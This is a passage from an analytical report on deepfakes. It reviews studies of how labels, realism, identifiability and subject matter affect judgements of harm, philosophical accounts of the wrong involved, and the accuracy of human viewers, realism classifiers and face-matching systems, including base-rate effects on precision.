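Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes an experiment by Michael Hameleers and his colleagues with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The researchers showed some of them a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters, or of the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma attacking immigration. Viewers found these videos much less believable than genuine speeches, but their opinion of the politicians still fell. Fact-checks made the videos even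 less credible but did not repair the politicians' reputations.

Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week. The study, run in 2021, used voice actors and visibly flawed videos, so a more convincing fake might do more harm. Fact-checks have also worked better in some other experiments. Still, the result suggests that a fake can hurt someone's reputation by association as well as by being believed, and a realism test based on deception does not address harm by association.

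Warnings in experiments are also hard to miss. Spearing and colleagues showed theirs on its own for at least five seconds before the video. By contrast, in the 2026 midterm campaign, the National Republican Senatorial Committee released a deepfake of the Texas Democrat James Talarico reading his old social media posts. The label "AI Generated" was in tiny letters in a corner, where many voters might overlook it, according to The American Prospect (2026).

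### What people think of labelled sexual deepfakes

Labels matter much less to people's judgements when the content is sexual. Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, asked a representative sample of American adults about deepfakes made without the depicted person's consent. Participants considered the sexual ones extremely harmful, and labelling them as fictional did not make them seem less wrong. Non-sexual deepfakes seemed substantially less wrong if they were labelled or did not show inherently defamatory conduct, such as illegal drug use.

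The public, then, seems to object to a fake depiction of a bribe mostly because it makes a false accusation, which a label at least partly corrects. Labeling a sexual deepfake doesn't address any of what people object to. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, reaches the same conclusion from feminist theory and argues that the central harm is making and circulating the images without consent.

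Kugler and Pace's result does not show that realism is irrelevant. A label changes what viewers believe about a video but not how it looks, so the participants were still judging lifelike videos. They might have felt differently about a drawing.

For *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), Umbach, Henry and colleagues surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in mid-2023. Respondents rated whether various acts should be crimes, from −2 (definitely not) to 2 (definitely). They rated sharing real intimate images without consent 0.27 points higher than sharing deepfakes of ordinary people. The gap between secretly filming someone and making a deepfake of them was 0.56 points.

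People in this survey therefore saw an actual recording as somewhat worse than an imitation. Kugler and Pace found no such gap in perceived harm, and their participants thought deepfakes slightly more blameworthy than genuine images. The two surveys asked different questions, and someone may consider two acts equally harmful but be less sure that both should be crimes.

Umbach and colleagues described deepfake pornography in their questionnaire as "realistic-looking" and hard to recognise as fake, and they did not vary how realistic the fakes were. In every country, the median respondent strongly disagreed with the statement that people shouldn't get upset about an altered video of themselves.

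### Judgements when both tests are met

In *Violation of my body*, Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 315 Americans to imagine that someone had secretly used AI to make a realistic video of them. Every scenario therefore met both the realism and identifiability tests. The scenarios varied in what the video showed, who made it and why, and each participant judged three of the 18 combinations.

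Participants' opinions varied widely even though realism and identity stayed the same. Only 32% objected to a partner making an entertainment video of them playing a sport, while at least 82% objected to sexual videos in every scenario. People were also far more tolerant of a video made for entertainment than of one made to harm them. One participant called it "really creepy" for a stranger to make even a sports video for sexual pleasure.

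Subject matter and purpose thus explained much of people's objections. A model can usually identify the subject, but it can identify the purpose only if the user reveals it. A rule that treated all realistic depictions of identifiable people alike would group the sports video with the sexual one, which few of these participants did.

Judgements of harm also depend on who the victim is. Eaton (2025) showed nearly 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia sexualised deepfakes that differed only in the victim's gender and race. Participants thought the women were more harmed than the men, according to *When Deepfakes Harm, Some Victims Are Taken Less Seriously*. The difference may reflect what women actually suffer or a stereotype that men don't mind, and a survey of observers is not enough to establish which.

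### Famous faces, private people and borrowed bodies

More than half of the targets in the 4chan material that Cui and colleagues collected were not celebrities. Fame doesn't reliably predict how much a fake can hurt someone. A student whose classmates recognise her in a fake may have to face them the next day, and it doesn't help her much that strangers don't know who she is.

Fame made almost no difference in the survey by Umbach and colleagues. Respondents rated paying for a deepfake of an ordinary person only 0.03 points more deserving of punishment than paying for one of a celebrity. An earlier experiment by Dean Fido and his colleagues, who gave each of 290 British participants one of four scenarios (PsyPost, 2022), found a larger gap. According to Brigham and colleagues' summary, participants considered deepfakes of celebrities less harmful and less criminal, especially if the celebrity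 was a man. The results may differ because Umbach's respondents rated celebrities and ordinary people in the same list, which probably encouraged consistent answers.

The number of victims is harder to establish. In the survey by Umbach and colleagues, 2.2% of respondents said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a deepfake sexual video of them. Men were about twice as likely as women to report that someone had made one, although most of the sexual deepfakes that researchers find online show women. The question covered only videos, not the still images that nudification apps produce, and respondents could report only fakes they knew about. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) similarly found that altered images were the least common kind of image-based abuse, while almost a quarter of respondents had experienced some kind.

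A face swap also uses a second person, whose body appears with someone else's face. She is often a sex worker, and viewers usually can't identify her. *Judgements of Deepfake Sexual Abuse Victims Differ* reports an experiment in which 321 participants read about victims whose face or body someone had used. They considered the act equally criminal in both cases, but they blamed the victim more and expected her to suffer less when only her body had been used. Describing her as a sex worker strengthened the effect.

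Identifiability therefore influences how much sympathy a victim receives, but that does not mean it should. The woman whose body appears may recognise herself even if nobody else does, and she did not agree to this use of her body. Most identifiability tests would protect the person whose face appears but not her, unless she had a distinctive tattoo or birthmark.

### The missing comparison between cartoons and photographs

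The most direct way to test whether realism matters would be to show participants a photo-like image and a cartoon of the same person in the same situation. No published experiment seems to do this and measure harm to the person shown. Participants would have to recognise the person equally well in both versions, or a difference in their judgements might reflect how recognisable the person was instead of the style.

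In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler come closest to testing whether harm depends on realism. They showed 802 people the same false message about the same politician as a deepfake, a crudely edited video or a genuine video with a misleading context. But all three versions were video, so the experiment compares methods of deception and cannot show how people would react to a drawing.

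One participant in Brigham and colleagues' survey compared a sexual video with a drawing without being prompted. The participant disliked the idea of a stranger making the video, but reasoned that nobody could stop the stranger from fantasising or "drawing a picture". Creatives Unite's *How AI-generated sexual images cause real harm* reports that some X users defended the edited photographs during the Grok scandal by calling them "no more real than a Tom & Jerry cartoon". The participant treated a drawing as more tolerable than a realistic video, while the X users denied that realism makes any difference. Neither remark is evidence of how people in general would judge the same scene in two styles.

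Laws that exclude drawings of adults therefore rest on a guess that drawings do less harm than lifelike images, and on the aim of protecting caricature. The guess may well be right, because a lifelike image lets viewers feel that they are seeing the person's body and a simple cartoon does not. But the size of the difference is unknown, and it could be small for a detailed drawing that classmates pass around.

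### Why a known fake might still be wrong

Surveys can show that people object to fakes even when they know they are fake, and philosophers have tried to explain what is wrong with them. Carl Öhman set out the problem as the "pervert's dilemma". As Umbach and colleagues summarise it, most people don't condemn private sexual fantasies, and a deepfake that someone makes and keeps private resembles a fantasy, so it is hard to say why only the deepfake is wrong. Öhman answers that the deepfake seems acceptable only when considered in isolation, and becomes objectionable as part of a wider pattern of gender inequality and violence against women.

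This answer explains why a large trade in such images is worse than the individual images added together, and it doesn't depend on anyone being deceived. But it makes the wrong to an individual depend on what happens to other people. A man whose colleague makes a sexual deepfake of him also seems to have a complaint of his own, as would a woman in a perfectly equal society. *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* (Benn, 2025) explains the wrong more directly, arguing that an image can be "of" someone because it uses either their likeness or their photograph. Making pornography in either way requires the person's consent, whereas a fantasy doesn't use their likeness or photograph in the same sense.

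Benn's account does not require realism, since a cartoon can also use someone's likeness. It does not always require identifiability either, because the woman whose body appears in a face swap has a claim even if nobody recognises her. The difficult case is a sketch from memory that the artist never shows anyone. It depicts a real person, but it seems much closer to a fantasy than to a manipulated photograph. Benn's principle also applies to the sketch, which some people will think goes too far.

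Adrienne de Ruiter argues that the distinct wrong of deepfakes is the manipulation of someone's digital image and voice. She considers these so closely tied to a person's identity that others should not use them to portray someone in ways that person would object to. This objection applies to harmless-looking content as well as sexual material, and it explains why labelling a deepfake does not necessarily make it acceptable.

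The main difficulty is that politicians object to most satire. If their objection is enough to make a portrayal wrong, then both the deepfake and the cartoon of the bribe are wrong. De Ruiter can reply that her argument concerns lifelike digital copies, not drawings. But her theory then depends heavily on realism, and she needs to explain why an imitation of someone's face belongs to that person in a way that a good caricature does not. One possible reason is that the imitation copies the person's actual features, but software can also turn a photograph into a cartoon.

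Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins give realism a smaller role. They argue that people have a right not to have others tamper with their social identity, roughly who they are in the eyes of others, because such tampering affects their control over their relationships. They argue that distributing a deliberately false depiction violates that right. Deepfakes are especially worrying because they are hard to doubt, so realism makes the wrong worse but isn't essential to it. They are less sure that making a sexual deepfake and keeping it private is inherently wrong.

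One could reply that a fake doesn't tamper with anything if everyone knows it is fictional, because nobody forms a false belief about the person. Hameleers's experiment is a partial answer, since viewers thought less of Pelosi and Buma even though they doubted the videos. But a good editorial cartoon also lowers people's opinion of a politician without deceiving them. Story and Jenkins would then have to say that the cartoon violates the same right but has a better justification. That seems reasonable when the person depicted is a politician, but less so when it is a classmate.

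In *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, Keren-Paz (2025) makes a legal argument based on privacy. He compares private information to a gene, which can have several variants. If a person's naked body is private, he argues, so is every version of it, accurate or invented. He would therefore let people sue over intimate fakes that viewers know to be fake, including drawings. He would not allow claims over fictional characters unless the audience could reasonably take the character for a real person.

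This is probably the clearest argument for an identity test without a realism test. The obvious objection is that an artist who has never seen someone naked reveals no secret by drawing them that way, and some privacy scholars think privacy law should mainly concern true facts. Keren-Paz answers that control is what matters, and that victims shouldn't have to discuss in court how closely a fake resembles their body. That practical point is strong, but the wrong he describes could equally be called an insult to dignity.

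### Harm to people outside the picture

The most familiar worry about third parties is that deepfakes will weaken trust in genuine recordings. Regina Rini argues that recordings act as a backstop for what people say. They can settle a dispute about an event, and the possibility of being recorded encourages people to tell the truth. If fakes become common, even authentic recordings lose some of this force. This harm depends on realism but not identifiability, and it comes from the accumulation of fakes, so any single image contributes little.

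Some experimental evidence supports this concern. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, falsely flagging the genuine video reduced the share of participants who relied on it from 89.7% to 65.8%. A politician could similarly benefit from calling a genuine but embarrassing recording a deepfake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports that this strategy may work.

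The best reply to Rini is that people have always had to judge recordings by their source. Forged letters did not make all letters worthless, because readers learned to ask where a letter came from. Clark and Lewandowsky's participants also erred mostly in the other direction, by relying on a video they knew was fake. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* notes that much of the literature on deepfakes' harm to society is speculative. Rini's argument is a good reason to protect reliable sources of evidence but a weaker one to block any particular image.

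Realistic pictures can also harm people who merely resemble the face in them. The American Prospect reports that activists have shared images of immigration officers "unmasked" by AI. The software cannot recover the features behind a mask, so it makes them up. The resulting face may belong to nobody, or it may resemble someone who has never worked for the agency. A check on whether the user intended to depict a real individual would not protect that person.

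Images of invented people may affect how viewers treat real ones. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) reports that one group of participants rated AI-generated faces at 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness, compared with 2.99 for photographs of real people. In a later group, participants who saw the AI-generated faces before assessing real job candidates rated those candidates as less hireable and less trustworthy than participants who had seen real faces did. Faces retouched with an ordinary beauty filter did not have this effect.

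The statistical evidence is modest, and another comparison in the paper showed no significant difference in how often candidates advanced to an interview. The AI-generated faces were also far more attractive than the others, so beauty may have caused the effect instead of realism, and an idealised drawing might do the same. The effect probably did not require deception, since an earlier group of participants could generally tell the AI-generated faces from real ones.

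The argument that sexual images of invented children encourage abuse also concerns harm to people who are not in the picture. As with images of attractive faces, the harm would come from what viewers learn to expect or accept, and labelling the image or confirming that it shows nobody real would not prevent that. A developer can adopt a rule against generating sexual images of children, but it can hardly refuse to generate attractive faces.

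## How can people and software judge whether an image is realistic?

People can often tell generated pictures from photographs, but their success depends heavily on which pictures researchers show them. In recent experiments with still images, average accuracy ranged from 41% to 85%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Software can often separate photo-like pictures from cartoons. But when the target pictures are rare, even a fairly accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms.

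### How often do people mistake generated images for photographs?

Most experiments show one picture at a time and ask whether it is real or AI-generated. To make the task hard, Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, ran descriptions of real photographs through the image generator Midjourney several times and kept the most realistic results. In 233 sessions of 20 pictures each, 165 people were right 54% of the time.

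Other studies found much higher accuracy. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people on portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, and the average score was 85%. In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, Kamali and colleagues collected almost 750,000 judgements from 50,444 people, who correctly identified 76% of the generated pictures and 74% of the photographs.

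Pavão acknowledges that choosing the most convincing fakes lowered the scores, but argues that people who post fakes online choose them in the same way. However, in the main phase of their experiment, Kamali and colleagues also used the most photorealistic images they could make, so selection can't explain the whole gap, and the generator matters as well.

Newer generators do not always produce more convincing faces. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on faces from five systems. Before any training, participants judged about 57% of single pictures correctly when the fakes came from StyleGAN2 (2020), compared with 75–82% for GPT-5 and 88–89% for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The newer pictures often had a polished, idealised look that people noticed, while StyleGAN2's errors were small and local. StyleGAN2 probably also had an advantage because its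 standard face model was trained on the photo collection that supplied the experiment's real faces.

Accuracy also varies among viewers. In Kim and Kim's study, it fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age among people using phones, so a 60-year-old would score about 18 points lower than a 30-year-old. The decline was less than half as steep among people using computers. These differences support the European Commission's decision to consider an image's likely audience instead of an average viewer.

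Results for video are just as uneven. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) found that 87 viewers recognised 79% of clips that AI had animated from a still image but only 43% of clips it had made from text. The viewers also mistook more than a third of the real footage for AI. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) covers many more clips, about 17,850, each judged three times. Reviewers correctly labelled generated clips 60% of the time and real ones 72% of the time, with "uncertain" answers not counted as correct.

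### What does "indistinguishable" mean if viewers are guessing?

It is sensible to count a fake as indistinguishable from a photograph if viewers call it real as often as they call genuine photographs real. Pavão's participants called 56% of the genuine photographs and 48% of the fakes real. This gap is small, so the fakes nearly passed the test. A rule requiring a large majority of viewers to believe an image is real would make less sense, because many of the genuine photographs would fail it.

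Viewers can also find fakes more convincing than photographs. In an experiment with faces generated by ChatGPT, reported in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, participants judged 62% of the real faces to be real, compared with about 80% of the synthetic ones. Strictly speaking, they distinguished the two groups, because they accepted the fakes as real more often than the photographs. That should not help a defendant charged under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, whose realism test is meant to cover pictures that pass for authentic ones.

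A court or moderator has to judge a particular picture, and the average accuracy for one generator's images is a poor guide to that. In Pavão's study, accuracy on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%, even though all the fakes came from the same version of Midjourney and the same person had selected them.

Experiments also differ from ordinary viewing. Participants know that some pictures are fake and look for mistakes. Pavão's participants took 7.3 seconds per picture on average and did better when they looked for longer. Someone scrolling through a feed may look at a picture for less than a second and have no reason to doubt it. Statutes that refer to a reasonable person don't specify how long that person looks or whether anyone has warned them that the picture might be fake, and these details could change the result for a picture with a six-fingered hand.

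Viewers' confidence is only a rough guide to their accuracy. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) reports that 110 people who judged older deepfake videos rated their confidence about 12 percentage points above their accuracy. Telling them the correct answers and letting them try again raised accuracy on one set of videos from 63% to 68%.

Training can help more, especially if it covers the specific generator that made the image. Guo and colleagues gave some participants a short video and practice questions about the typical flaws in GPT-5's faces, and the participants' accuracy on single pictures rose from 82% to 94%. A general course on all five generators left accuracy on GPT-5's pictures almost unchanged, at about 75%, because participants caught more fakes but also rejected more real photographs. The gains from training had not significantly declined five months later. A platform could therefore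 benefit from training its moderators, but it would have to update the course as generators changed.

### Rating realism

Recognising that AI made a picture is different from judging how realistic it is. Someone may notice an extra finger and correctly answer "AI", even though the picture otherwise looks like a photograph. Most of these experiments also leave out cartoons, so they don't measure how well people separate photo-like pictures from stylised ones.

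Giakoumoglou and colleagues asked people to rate realism directly. Their raters considered photorealism, naturalness and plausibility together and scored each picture by whichever was weakest. The last column applies their scale to versions of the bribe picture.

| Rating | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N/A | Clearly stylised or abstract | Cartoon of the politician |
| No | Clearly synthetic, or a completely implausible scene | Politician on the Moon without a spacesuit |
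| Potentially | Somewhat realistic, with obvious errors or a highly improbable scene | Politician with a conspicuous sixth finger |
| Likely | Highly realistic, with flaws that are easy to overlook | Politician with slightly blurred fingers |
| Yes | Indistinguishable from a real photograph | Flawless photo-like version |

Eight people rated 1,500 generated images, with at least four ratings per image. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. The raters agreed less about realism (0.46) than about hate speech (0.61), sexual content (0.85) or violence (0.85).

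This is evidence for subject-matter rules, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the realism scale makes fine distinctions. If one rater chooses "likely" and another chooses "yes", they count as disagreeing, even though most content rules would treat both pictures the same way. Raters might agree more if they only had to choose between photo-like and stylised. However, all the raters had a Greek cultural background and knew that every picture was AI-generated, so a more varied group without that knowledge might agree less.

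Automatic measures of image quality cannot replace these ratings. Two widely used measures had almost no correlation with the human realism scores because they give high scores to attractive images that match the prompt, which can include cartoons.

### How software classifies style

To build a style classifier, developers collect pictures that people have labelled, for example as photo-like or stylised. They train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting it so that its scores better match the labels. The classifier gives each new picture a score, and developers choose a threshold above which a picture counts as photo-like. A lower threshold catches more photo-like pictures but also flags more drawings.

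The classifier's scores reflect the judgements of the people who labelled its training pictures. If they disagreed about glossy computer graphics, its scores for such pictures will be unreliable. It may also fail on styles that were rare or absent in the training pictures.

Some commercial tools report style separately from subject. Amazon's Rekognition, which checks images for nudity, violence and similar content, can also mark a picture as animated or illustrated. A platform can then apply a stricter rule to a photo-like nude than to a drawn one.

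Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested Rekognition, OpenAI's moderation tool and Google's open ShieldGemma on the same 1,500 images. They measured how well the tools recognised harmful subjects, but did not test how well the tools judged realism. Precision is the share of flagged images that human raters also considered harmful, and recall is the share of harmful images that the tool flagged.

| Tool | Sexual content: precision | Sexual content: recall | Violence: precision | Violence: recall |
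|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 98% | 30% | 93% | 69% |
| Rekognition | 65% | 71% | 94% | 63% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 20% | 59% | 37% |

The low recall of OpenAI's tool for sexual content is largely due to the threshold the researchers chose. They flagged images that scored above 0.5, which missed about 70% of the explicit ones. But in about 92% of possible pairs of one explicit and one safe image, the tool scored the explicit one higher. A lower threshold would have caught many more explicit images, though it would also have flagged some safe ones. ShieldGemma ranked such pairs no better than chance, so no threshold would have helped it much.

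Rules about subject matter are easy to automate only for some subjects. OpenAI's tool and Rekognition did far worse on stereotypes than on sexual content or violence, while ShieldGemma did about as poorly on stereotypes as on sexual content. None of the three did better than chance at ranking pictures with stereotypes, and Rekognition flagged none of those pictures.

### AI detectors answer another question

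Platforms also use software that estimates whether AI made a picture, not how real the picture looks. These detectors lose accuracy as generators change. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, found that existing detectors performed worse on high-quality images from newer models such as GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2.

It is not settled whether people or software are better at this task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that the best general models that can answer questions about pictures now detect such portraits better than young adults do. The models' confidence is a less reliable guide to their accuracy than people's is. For video, *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) reports that people outperformed the automated detectors tested. However, that study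 averaged several people's ratings of each video, which removes many individual mistakes, so a single moderator would probably do worse.

*Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the labels "real" and "fake" with "authentic" and "plausibly deniable". The researchers' software tests how closely an image generator can reproduce a given picture. If the copy is close enough, the software labels the picture "plausibly deniable", because its pixels cannot prove that a camera took it. The researchers set the threshold so that the software should label only about 1% of generated pictures "authentic".

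This is close to a literal test of indistinguishability, but it tests whether a photograph could pass for an AI image rather than the reverse. An ordinary snapshot can be plausibly deniable because a generator could have made it, but that is no reason to restrict it. The labels are more useful for deciding whether to trust a picture as evidence than whether a policy on realistic content applies to it.

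### OpenAI's test for realistic children

Few companies publish error rates for classifiers that judge realism. OpenAI did so in 2024 for the first version of Sora, which was supposed to reject uploads of realistic pictures of children but allow animated or sketched ones. A correct classifier would have flagged only the first group in this table.

| Picture shows | Number tested | Flagged as a realistic child | Share flagged | Share classified correctly |
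|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 | 2.6% | 97.4% |
| Stylised adult | 965 | 7 | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| Stylised child | 1,050 | 323 | 30.8% | 69.2% |

The percentages here come from OpenAI's counts. The system card gives accuracy figures of 99.28% for realistic adults and 97.37% for stylised ones, but the two appear to be swapped.

The classifier judged age much better than style. It wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of pictures of realistic adults, which differ from the target only in age, but almost 31% of pictures of stylised children, which differ only in style. Looking childlike seems to have raised the score so much that a drawing often passed the threshold despite its style.

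Of the 1,921 flagged pictures, 1,555 showed realistic children, a precision of 81%. But pictures of realistic children made up almost a third of the test set, and they would normally be a much smaller share of what people upload.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose users upload 100,000 pictures of people, of which 1,000 show realistic children. The numbers in the next table are also assumptions, chosen to show how the base rate affects precision, but the share flagged in each group matches OpenAI's test.

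| Picture shows | Assumed uploads | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic child | 1,000 | 979 |
| Realistic adult | 59,000 | 1,550 |
| Stylised adult | 30,000 | 218 |
| Stylised child | 10,000 | 3,076 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,823 |

Only 979 of the 5,823 flags are correct, so precision falls from 81% to about 17%. This happens because the other groups are now much larger than the target group. The classifier still flags nearly 98% of the images of realistic children, and its error rate within each group is unchanged.

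More than half of the flagged images are drawings and cartoons of children. If the classifier judged style perfectly, these false flags and those for stylised adults would disappear, but precision would still be only about 39%, because it would still wrongly flag 1,550 realistic images of adults.

Whether it is acceptable for only 17% of flags to be correct depends on what happens after a flag. In Sora, a user whose harmless drawing was flagged could not turn it into a video, which is a minor inconvenience given that the filter stopped nearly all uploads of realistic children. If the same flag led to an account ban or a police report, the service would be accusing about five innocent users for every correct flag.

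OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives newer figures for a classifier based on the one in Sora. The classifier sorts uploads into three groups: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult and photorealistic child. It found 99% of the photorealistic people in a test set of nearly 4,000 images, with a precision of 90.5%. These figures imply that it mistook about 210 of the stylised pictures, roughly one in nine, for photo-like ones.

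OpenAI's classifier correctly labelled 97% of the pictures of photorealistic children (recall), and 80% of the pictures it gave that label did show them (precision). OpenAI had tuned it to treat borderline ages as "child", and it correctly labelled only 78% of photorealistic adults. More than a quarter of the test pictures showed photorealistic children, so precision would also be lower in ordinary use, where such pictures are rarer.

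OpenAI's more recent system cards for image models report how often the whole safety system fails, but don't separately report how accurately it judges realism. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether newer classifiers still confuse drawings of children with photographs.

### Borderline styles

Well before today's image generators, researchers studied whether people and forensic software could tell photorealistic computer graphics from photographs. *AI Images vs. Real Photographs* recounts this research, including a study which found that how well people identified computer-generated portraits depended heavily on training and incentives.

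Pictures made with the same technique can differ in how realistic they look. An architect's 3D rendering of an unbuilt house can pass for a photograph, but a character from a 3D-animated film usually can't, even with lifelike lighting and skin texture, because the eyes and head are too large. A classifier trained to recognise "3D render" as a style would group the two together. A picture can also be photo-like in some respects and stylised in others, as the film character is, which a single score would not capture.

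Photographs that look painted cause the opposite difficulty. In the data behind the comparison of vision-language models with young adults, 69% of people said they used a painting-like look to spot AI portraits, and 65% said they used texture. Kim and Kim found that phone users who relied on these cues were slightly more accurate. But a real portrait can look painted after heavy retouching, and a generated portrait with unnaturally smooth skin may still be a lifelike depiction of someone. If such a generated portrait were sexual, the EU's test of a credible depiction would probably cover it, while the American "indistinguishable" test might not.

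Developers can handle borderline pictures by setting two thresholds. Pictures that score above the upper threshold count as photo-like, those below the lower one count as stylised, and those in between go to a slower check or get whichever treatment would do less harm if wrong. OpenAI follows the same reasoning when it treats borderline ages as "child". However, the middle group could be large, and Giakoumoglou and colleagues' agreement figures suggest that human reviewers would often disagree about it.

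### Stylised images can become realistic later

A realism test applies only to how a picture looks when it is checked. Image editors can later change the picture's style while keeping much of its content, and OpenAI says ChatGPT Images 2.5 keeps more of the details in such edits than earlier versions did. A cartoon that one service allowed could therefore become a photo-like picture in another.

A service can handle style conversions made on its own system by checking each edited image as a new one. OpenAI checks the uploaded image and the request together, so it can block a harmful conversion before generating anything. These checks don't help if the user converts the image with another company's tool or an open-weight model.

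This weakens the case for judging pictures by style alone, but how much depends on what the cartoon contributes. A simple cartoon of the politician taking a bribe contributes little, because someone who can make photo-like pictures with the second tool could have described the scene to it directly. A detailed drawing that preserves a private person's features contributes more, especially if the second tool could not have produced that person's likeness from a name. Even then, the person converting the drawing often has the original photograph and could have used that instead.

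## How can software tell whether an image shows a real person?

Software cannot tell from an image alone whether the person in it exists. It has to compare the image with information about real people, usually a gallery of known faces, and it can correctly match only people in that gallery. Most private people are not in any gallery a content filter could use. Companies therefore rely on substitutes, such as treating everyone in an uploaded photograph as real or asking people to register their faces.

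Nudity and photographic style are properties of a picture, so developers can train a classifier to detect them from examples. But identity is a relation between a picture and someone in the world. Suppose an image generator invents the politician in a picture of a bribe, and a man with the same face lives in another country. His neighbours may think the picture shows him, even though it would look the same if he didn't exist.

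Identical twins, who make up 0.7% of the US population according to *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), raise the same problem. A portrait of one twin can often pass for the other, so viewers need to know how it was made to be sure which twin it shows. Grother, who works on face recognition at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that software confuses identical twins too.

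Some AI models can name a celebrity in a photograph without searching a gallery of known faces. But they learned those names from captioned pictures in their training data, which serve the same purpose as a gallery and, like one, don't include everyone.

### How face matching works

A face-matching system compares two pictures in four steps:

1. It finds the face in each picture and aligns it.
2. A neural network converts each face into an embedding, a list of numbers. Developers train the network so that pictures of the same person get similar lists.
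3. The system compares the two embeddings and calculates a similarity score.
4. If the score reaches a threshold, the system treats the two pictures as the same person. Whoever runs the system chooses the threshold.

Interpreting a score requires knowing which algorithm produced it. Grother ran several algorithms on two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm gave a score of 0.41, which was a strong match, while a 2014 algorithm gave 0.56, which was a failed match. The important measure is the false match rate, which is how often two different people would score that high. For the 2025 algorithm's score, this rate was below one in two million.

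Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but makes the system miss more genuine matches. People can also alter a picture to defeat an identity check, so the absence of a match doesn't prove that the person shown is invented.

Software can compare a face with one reference picture, which is called verification, or with everyone in a gallery, which is called a search. A phone uses verification when its owner unlocks it. Police often run searches without a threshold and have a person review the closest candidates. A search without a threshold would be useless for deciding whether a face is invented, because it would always return somebody.

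### How accurate is it?

NIST regularly tests commercial face recognition algorithms. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports verification results from March 2026. With the false match rate set at one in a million, Iris ID's algorithm failed to match 1.08% of pairs of border photographs that showed the same person. It ranked 112th of more than 350 on this test, so the leading algorithms miss fewer.

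Searches can also be very accurate. Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched for it with photographs from other years. Recent algorithms ranked the portrait first with a high score, even for some photographs taken in shadow or from the side. He expects a leading algorithm to succeed if the person is in the gallery, the gallery photograph is not too old, and the picture used for the search is reasonably clear and unmanipulated.

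A deepfake by definition fails the last of these conditions, and a private person usually fails the first, so NIST's figures are a best case for a content filter. Old photographs cause missed matches even without manipulation. One 2024 algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose gallery photographs showed them as young teenagers ten years earlier. Very small pictures can cause false matches, because two strangers may get a high score when there is little detail to tell them apart.

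False matches are more common for some groups than others. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that they arise mainly because two people have similar features, and that they occur even with flawless photographs. An algorithm may be worse at telling members of a group apart if its training data included too few of them.

False matches can be far more common for some demographic groups than for others. Grother describes search tests in which each algorithm's threshold produced a false match in roughly 1 in 500 searches for East European women. At such a threshold, one algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 16 East Asian women but about 1 in 1,300 East European men. A generator that used this algorithm to block images of real people could refuse far more images of invented East Asian women than of invented European men. However, NIST (2019) found that some algorithms did not have such high false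 positive rates in searches, and that the most equitable were also among the most accurate.

### How often would an invented face match somebody?

Suppose a company checks every generated face against a gallery of 10,000 people and blocks any that match, with a false match rate of one in a million per comparison. The chance that an invented face matches nobody in the gallery is 0.999999 to the power of 10,000, or about 99%, so the company would block about 1% of invented faces by mistake. In general, the share blocked by mistake is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the false match rate and N is the number of people in the gallery.

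| People in gallery | Average false matches per invented face | Invented faces that match somebody |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | About 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | About 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | About 63% |
| 12 million | 12 | Almost all |

The last column assumes that the comparisons are independent and all have the same false match rate, but neither is quite true. A face with common features may match several people who resemble one another, while an unusual face matches nobody. The false matches would then be spread over fewer invented faces, which would lower the percentages but not change the averages in the middle column. NIST also warns that some search algorithms don't just compare the face with each person in turn. The formula does not apply to those algorithms, so only a separate search test can measure their errors.

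Grother gives an example in which a gallery holds 80,000 people from one group and 20,000 from another. The false match rate is one in 10 million within the larger group and one in 100,000 within the smaller, and nobody matches across groups. If the operator searches for 1,000 people from each group who are not in the gallery, the larger group gets about 8 false matches and the smaller gets about 200.

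A company could raise its threshold to reduce false matches, and with a large gallery it would have to. Grother's searches suggest this can work for real photographs. But a generated likeness may be recognisable without being exact, so it will probably score lower than a real photograph of the person. A stricter threshold would then miss more of the images the rule is meant to stop.

### Why private people are missing

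A gallery needs at least one picture of each person, with a label that identifies them. A company can collect these for film stars and heads of government, but it has no similar source for a town councillor or a student. A gallery of the world's 100,000 most famous people would include only about one person in 80,000. In the 4chan material described earlier, more than half of the people depicted were not celebrities.

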